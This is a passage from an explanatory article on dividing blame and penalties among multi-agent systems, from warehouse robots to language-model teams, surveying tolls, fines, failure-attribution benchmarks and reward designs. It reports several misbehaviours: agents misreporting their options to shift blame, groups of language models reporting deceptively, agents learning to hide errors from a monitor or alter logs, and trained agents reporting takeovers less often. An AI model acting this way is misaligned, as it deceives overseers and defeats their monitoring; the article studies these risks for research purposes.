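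*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly closes this gap. It adds prices to a graph of local interactions like the one in C-LQL, which allows costs that depend on several neighbours. It also gives each agent a counterfactual reward, related to the difference reward, so it still has to assign credit and blame. According to a 2025 survey cited in the paper, decentralised handling of constraints is a key open problem.

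Prices can also reveal information that an owner would like to keep private. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) have agents exchange these prices only with their immediate neighbours, which would help robots from different companies. But each agent has its own safety limit, so somebody must first divide the joint limit among them. The agents also still cooperate to maximise a common total.

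### Charging robots with different owners

Owners with separate interests may ignore a shared limit unless they are penalized for exceeding it. The standard economic remedy is a tax on harm to others, which Arthur Pigou set out in 1920. Economists usually advise setting the tax at the extra harm that one more user causes. In the corridor, this tax is the same as the difference reward. When three robots block the way, removing any one of them would leave it blocked, so none of them is taxed and they all stay.

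Charging a flat toll for each big shelf taken through the corridor works better. Suppose detouring through the aisle costs three robots 1, 2.22 and 6, in the same units as the toll. At a toll of 4, the first two take the aisle and the third pays to use the corridor, which leaves room for people to get past. The robots with the cheapest detours are the ones that leave, and no central program needs to know their policies. Whoever sets the toll can find a suitable amount by raising it until people can get past.

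If the three agents would each lose 2.22 by taking a detour, a toll either empties the corridor or leaves all of them in it. An auction for the single place would solve this. If the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each owner does best by bidding what the place is worth to them, as long as the owners don't collude.

RECON's blame could also be used as a charge, but the amounts would then matter more than they do in RECON, because owners would compare the charge with the cost of the detour. Shares that add up to the total harm can be too small to make the detour worthwhile. Under the logarithmic penalty with $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, eleven robots with big shelves each get an equal share of 2.26, just above the 2.22 cost of detouring through the aisle. With twelve robots, the share falls to 2.14, so all the owners would rather pay the charge than have their robots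 take the detour.

Someone also needs the authority to collect the money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists questions that still need work from other fields, including legal liability for harms that no single AI system caused.

### Would an agent accept its share?

A self-interested owner will look for ways to lower its bill, and giving the program false information may be easier than changing the robot's route. C-LQL is easy to exploit in this way. Suppose A falsely reports that waiting is outside its margin, so that entering is its only available action. The robots will then always agree that B should wait. If B does the same, both enter and block the corridor. The robots keep their task models private, which Choudhury and colleagues count as an advantage, but this also prevents B from checking A's claim.

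RECON assigns less blame to a robot that has fewer options. With two big shelves in the corridor and the threshold penalty, A and B each get a blame of 6. Suppose A's owner modifies it so that it always carries a big shelf. There is then no valid alternative in which A carries a smaller one, so RECON calculates that A couldn't have reduced the harm. A's blame falls to 4 and B's rises to 8, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

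RECON also relies on honest information about every robot's policy, and some evidence suggests that groups of agents are less honest than single ones. *When Agents Collude* (2026) tested seven language models alone and in groups and found more deceptive reporting in the groups, even when the risk of detection was high.

Monitoring can also fail if agents learn from the monitor's judgements. *AgentForesight* (2026), which presents a model that watches teams of agents for serious errors, warns that agents trained on signals similar to the monitor's could learn to hide those errors. It recommends keeping separate logs, auditing afterwards and updating the monitor regularly. In RECON the two signals are the same, because the robots plan to minimise the blame that the program calculates. Its robots can only replan their routes, but agents with more freedom might learn to alter the records.

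### A claimed guarantee for fines

Alqithami (2025) claims to prove in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* that fines based on blame keep harm below a fixed ceiling, even when some agents are hostile. The framework logs what the agents do and raises an alarm when rule-breaking increases. It then traces the causes back through the log and gives each agent a share of the responsibility, with the shares adding up to 1. For the next $H$ steps, it fines each responsible agent $\lambda$ times its share. It can also override an agent's forbidden actions, a step Alqithami calls policy patching.

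The theorem applies when $\lambda H$ exceeds $g_{max}$, the most that hostile agents can gain in one step. The long-run fraction of interactions that break a rule is then supposed to be at most

$$\eta^* = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g_{max}}$$

where $\alpha$ here is the rate of false alarms. Take $\alpha = 0.05$, $H = 25$ and $g_{max} = 1$. A fine of $\lambda = 0.06$ meets the condition, since $\lambda H$ is 1.5, but the ceiling is then 2.5, or 250% of all interactions, which rules out nothing. The ceiling is below 100% only if $\lambda H$ exceeds $g_{max} + \alpha H$, which is 2.25 here. The proof also needs this stricter condition, because its main inequality isn't negative without it.

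The stricter condition isn't enough either, because it compares a fine over 25 steps with the gain from a single step. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the theorem gives a ceiling of 83%, but an agent that gains 1 at every step and pays at most 0.1 will break the rule every time. Alqithami says elsewhere that $\lambda$ is larger than $g_{max}$ by design, which would deter a lone offender during the fine. But joint harm spreads responsibility across agents, and if ten agents share it equally, each pays only a tenth of $\lambda$.

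The hostile agents in Alqithami's model can also behave in any way, so fines may not deter them. The proof subtracts the fines from a count of violations without showing that agents who pay them commit fewer violations, so the ceiling remains unproven.

The experiments don't support fines much either. In one simulation, agents share a limited resource and break a rule by taking too much. The table shows the fraction of interactions in which the rule was broken. Every method includes a basic fine of 0.2 per violation, and "blame-based fines" are the additional fines from the framework.

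| Agents | Ordinary learning | Blame-based fines only | Overrides only | Full framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.708 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

The blame-based fines made no measurable difference, and the overrides account for the whole improvement. This contradicts Alqithami's conclusion that local fines are sufficient. Larger fines might have worked, since agents still broke the rule more than half the time under the basic ones. A version of constrained learning did little better, at 0.752 with 50 agents.

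The full framework reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, by a median of 11.9%, with almost no change in the agents' total reward. Its advantage was smaller in larger groups, falling to 1.5% with 500 agents, none of them hostile.

Blame may still have been useful for deciding whom to override. Without it, violations returned to the level of ordinary learning. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, the agent with the most blame was one of them 97% of the time, excluding cases where the framework produced no score. RECON also uses blame to choose which robots replan, but ranking robots that have all done the same thing is harder than finding a few hostile agents.

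A simple rule that blocked excessive requests did best. It prevented every violation by design, and the agents earned more in total, 2.600 with 50 agents compared with 2.475 under the full framework. The equivalent in the corridor would be a gate that admits one big shelf at a time. The gate would have to count the big shelves inside, because a robot that enters alone does no harm, but it wouldn't need blame assignment, prices or honest reports from the robots.

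## Can blame be assigned among language-model agents?

A gate can control a corridor because big shelves are easy to count. Language-model agents do much of their work by writing to people, software and one another, and it's harder to tell how much one message contributed to a harm. Suppose a company runs one assistant for sales, one for billing and one for support. On the same day, each sends the same customer two emails and completes its task. The customer wouldn't mind two emails but complains about six. The complaint is a joint side effect, like the blocked corridor, and every step of using RECON to divide the blame for it would be difficult.

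### Where RECON breaks down

RECON begins with a monitor that calculates the joint penalty. Designers can agree on what counts as a blocked warehouse corridor, but they may not agree on how bad six emails are, or on whether the tone matters more than the number. Without an agreed score, the monitor can't determine whether the harm exceeds the tolerance, so there is no penalty to divide.

A language model could supply the score, but its judgements aren't stable. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) had a model judge medical answers three times against each of 206 criteria, using the setting that should make its output most repeatable. For 5.3% of the criteria, the three judgements of the whole team's answer differed. For 22.3%, the judgements differed for at least one subgroup of agents, which matters because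 a Shapley value depends on the subgroup scores.

The monitor also has to predict the joint outcome from the agents' separate policies, and that prediction depends on transition independence. The assistants violate this assumption because they may read each other's notes on the customer's file and write something different as a result. If billing hadn't written, support might have sent one long email, or three short ones. The blame resolver therefore can't change one agent's contribution while holding the others fixed.

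The resolver has at most two counterfactual neighbours to check for a robot's shelf. A message of ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, has about $10^{47}$ possible versions if the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. RECON needs the least harmful alternative, which for a nuisance email is usually to send nothing. The reducible amount then becomes an ordinary difference reward. If four emails are enough to make the customer complain, the reducible amount is zero for all three assistants, and RECON falls back on splitting the blame equally.

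RECON also has to score each alternative, which it does in the warehouse by evaluating a formula. With language models, scoring requires rerunning the rest of the task, and the outcome varies from run to run. If a harm occurs in about half of all runs, estimating its frequency with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 runs. For a team of five, the difference reward needs six such estimates (600 runs), and the exact Shapley value needs 31 (3,100 runs).

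### Which agent made the task fail?

Most research on blame among language-model agents studies teams that fail at a shared task. The standard benchmark is Who&When (2025). According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it consists of 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the first decisive error labeled in each run. An error is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. A method is given the log of a failed run and must identify the agent at fault and the step where that agent went wrong.

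The label applies the but-for test, so if two agents each make an error that would ruin the task by itself, neither error is decisive. Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* collected 100 failed runs from another benchmark and set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure.

Finding the step remains hard for recent models. *ReCast* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna go through logs from Who&When and a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, one step at a time. The model's top choice was correct in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the set of logs. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, did about as well, at 17% to 32%. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method compared was markedly more accurate at naming the agent than the step. A blame rule like RECON's charges agents, so naming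 the agent could be enough for it, but an agent that has to change its behaviour needs to know which action to change.

Part of the difficulty may be that the question has no single answer, as In, Kim and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They hired three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by only one. These figures imply that if one expert blames a step, the chance that a second does too is about 48%. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of how the team should have worked. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

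According to In and colleagues, earlier studies made language models look bad at this task because their benchmarks accepted only one answer. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared this ranking with one based on the experts' votes. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, well above the 0.13 expected from a random ranking but still far from the perfect score of 1. This measure differs from the share of correct steps on Who&When, so a good score on one doesn't refute a bad score on the other. Also, a step that only one of three experts marked may reflect that expert's mistake rather than a different point of view.

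A designer could turn the votes into shares of a penalty. If three experts blame agent A and one blames agent B, a penalty of 12 splits into 9 for A and 3 for B. But the votes measure how many experts noticed or objected to an action, so an agent that made a serious error that is hard to spot would get a small share.

Another way to get labels is to cause failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects an error, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known origin, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. A single injected error also can't produce the kind of harm in the corridor, where no single action is wrong.

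*AgenTracer* trains a small model on labels produced by injecting errors and by counterfactual replay, in which a program reruns a failed task with a step changed. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. When existing teams of agents received its diagnoses, their performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%. This is the closest parallel to RECON's sequence of assigning blame and then replanning, although the teams aimed to improve at their task, not to reduce harm to others.

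*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also relies on reruns. It regenerates one step with the same model, measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, and estimates Shapley values to account for interactions between steps. Its validation used synthetic cases with known causes, which provide little evidence about real teams. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that most attribution methods are limited in practice because they need either heavy computation or labels for individual steps.

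### Estimating contributions from a single run

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by analysing the text that the agents have already produced. Their method starts from a list of scored criteria for the final answer. For each criterion, a language model traces the relevant content back through the conversation to the agents that introduced it, combined it or passed it on. The method then finds the smallest groups of agents whose contributions would have been enough to meet the criterion, and uses the Shapley value to divide the score among the agents.

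In one of their examples, agent A extracts a patient's details and agent B uses them to diagnose a heart attack. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the original record. The diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either A and B together or C alone would have been enough. If $x_i$ is 1 when agent $i$ is in the group and 0 otherwise, the diagnosis is available when

$$f(x) = x_A x_B + x_C - x_A x_B x_C$$

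equals 1. Each term's value goes in equal parts to the agents in it. C therefore gets $10(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}) = 6.67$ points, while A and B get $10(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{3}) = 1.67$ each. Subtracting one agent at a time would have given all three nothing, because the diagnosis survives the loss of any one of them.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with detailed scoring criteria. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question. Because there were only seven possible groups of agents, the researchers could score them all and calculate exact Shapley values for comparison. In the table, rank agreement is 1 if a method puts the agents in the same order as the exact values, and the error is the total difference from those values, in points, across the three agents.

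| Method | Rank agreement | Error | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| One overall judgement by a language model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

The method was the most accurate of those that needed few calls, and it used a seventh as many as the exact calculation. The test favoured the method, however, because the agents didn't interact, which removes one of the main differences between language-model agents and robots. Jiang and colleagues also excluded the criteria on which the judge gave contradictory judgments. In a version with four agents, rank agreement fell to 0.665.

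For teams whose members build on one another's work, Jiang and colleagues had no exact answer to compare their estimates with. They instead corrupted each agent's output in turn and checked whether the score fell most for the agents with the largest estimated contributions. The correlation between estimated contribution and drop in score averaged 0.87 for moderate and severe corruption and 0.61 for mild corruption. Some agents contributed little but could still ruin the result, because they controlled what happened to the others' work. A rule based on contributions would give such an agent little credit in a good run, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do in a bad one.

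The method's most revealing mistakes involve penalties. One criterion, worth −10 points, concerned whether the answer unconditionally recommended immediate medical attention. Agent A recommended it only if the patient's blurred vision came with other symptoms, and otherwise suggested an eye examination within 24 to 48 hours. B and C didn't give the required advice at all, so every group of agents violated the rule. Yet the method treated B and C as if they would have complied without A, which confuses agents that triggered the violation with agents that avoided it.

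Suppose a team loses 10 points whenever its answer breaks this rule, and a team with no members loses nothing. Each agent's correct Shapley share is then 3.33, but the method's logic implies that A should bear all 10. In another case, all three agents failed to oppose an unproven treatment clearly enough, which led to a penalty of 9. The method assigned the entire penalty to B, which had described the treatment as a last resort, but each agent should have received 3.

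In both cases, the blame fell on an agent that had addressed the subject inadequately, while agents that had left it out received none. The method assigns blame by tracing text to its author, so it misses omissions. This is a serious problem for side effects, where every criterion is a penalty and the fault may be that no agent gave a warning. It also gives agents the wrong incentive, since B could have avoided all the blame by not mentioning the subject.

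### One reward for everyone, or a charge for each fault

In RECON's last step, each robot replans using its own penalty. A language model has no table of state values to recalculate, so the nearest equivalent is to train it with rewards. Developers then have to decide whether to give the whole team one reward or reward each agent for its own actions.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, which share files and a message board. After each task, all the agents receive a single reward based on the whole organisation's result. Training then reinforces or discourages everything they wrote by the same amount, without estimating any agent's contribution.

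This was enough to train useful teams. Over 200 training steps, average performance on 16 benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model scored 39.0% on a set of advanced mathematical proofs with eight specialists and 23.8% alone. It did better as a team on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by a mean of 3.6 points, but not on coding. A single agent with the same token budget recovered about four fifths of this gain, so much of it came from doing more work, and the team's main advantage was speed.

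The effects on safety were mixed. In tests of three scenarios, no agent seized control from people or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the engineers in the third scenario refused to sign a falsified safety report. But as training went on, agents became less likely to report a takeover or a cyberattack to people outside the organisation. Reports about the falsified document fell partway through training and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. If they are right, the decline is a negative side effect that dividing the reward among the agents wouldn't have prevented.

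Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward and penalise particular statements. Their method, CoSIR, trains agents on a simple game. A team has to pick the best of four options from a table of ratings, but each agent sees only part of the table. The method measures how far the team is from the answer by

$$\Phi(K) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

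where $y^*$ is the best option, $K_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen or heard, and $P$ is the probability that this information gives to the best option. A statement earns the amount by which it reduces $\Phi$. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, the agent that shared it earns 2 bits. Repeating something that everyone knows earns nothing and carries a small cost.

This is a difference reward for a single statement, and computing it takes little work because a program can calculate both values without rerunning the conversation. To earn a reward, the statement must have a helpful effect and be correct, and the agent must have evidence for it. A lucky guess therefore earns nothing, and a fabricated statement carries a further penalty. An agent that faithfully repeats a teammate's false report also earns no reward. Agents can also earn rewards for asking useful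 questions and for applying what they have heard.

Chen and colleagues compared CoSIR with training in the same game based only on the team's final result. The table shows average scores on seven collaborative tasks the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | Before training | Reward for the team's result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
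| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR's lead of about three points suggests that specific rewards help, but CoSIR also gives feedback far more often and rewards agents for correct arithmetic, so the lead may not come only from how it assigns credit. Its agents ignored their teammates in 22.8% of conversations, compared with 26.3% for the untrained models. They withheld information about equally often, at 18.7% and 18.5%.

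The results from *Avalon-M1* and CoSIR are compatible. One shows that a large model can learn to work in a team from a collective reward, and the other shows that smaller models learn more from individual rewards in a game where a program can check every statement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information. For example, nobody could calculate $\Phi$ for the assistants' emails.

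Shared rewards can also be combined with individual penalties. In *JADE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a planner and several specialists search for information and share a reward for the quality of the final answer, minus a penalty for rounds and searches. An agent that breaks the required output format gets an extra penalty of 1, which the others don't share. This fault is easy to assign to one agent because a program can check each output separately. The same approach would work for an assistant that sends a rude email, but not for the six polite emails.

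All three systems also train one model to play every role. A penalty for one agent therefore changes the others too, and a single developer controls the rewards. Neither is true of assistants from different suppliers. Each supplier could train its own model to send fewer emails, but a collective reward would require the suppliers to measure the same outcome and train on it together.

### When every task succeeds

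When a task fails, the developer knows which log to examine. The three assistants' logs record three successes, so a company that investigates only failures would never look at them. If the assistants come from different suppliers, perhaps only the customer will see all six emails.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published method or benchmark for dividing blame among language-model agents when each succeeds at its own task but together they cause harm as a side effect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* comes closest. It penalises favours that one agent does for another when they harm an absent team, but it doesn't divide blame for harm that several agents caused together. The Hugging Face incident of 2026, which Zarov and colleagues mention as a reason to study how groups of agents learn, is a different kind of case because it involved coordinated agents from one developer.

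In principle, the company could get the missing comparison by replaying the day without the billing assistant and checking whether the customer still complains. But it would have to simulate the customer. If the real customer objects to the fourth email and the simulated one objects to the sixth, the replay will wrongly suggest that each assistant could have prevented the complaint by staying silent, when none could have done so alone.
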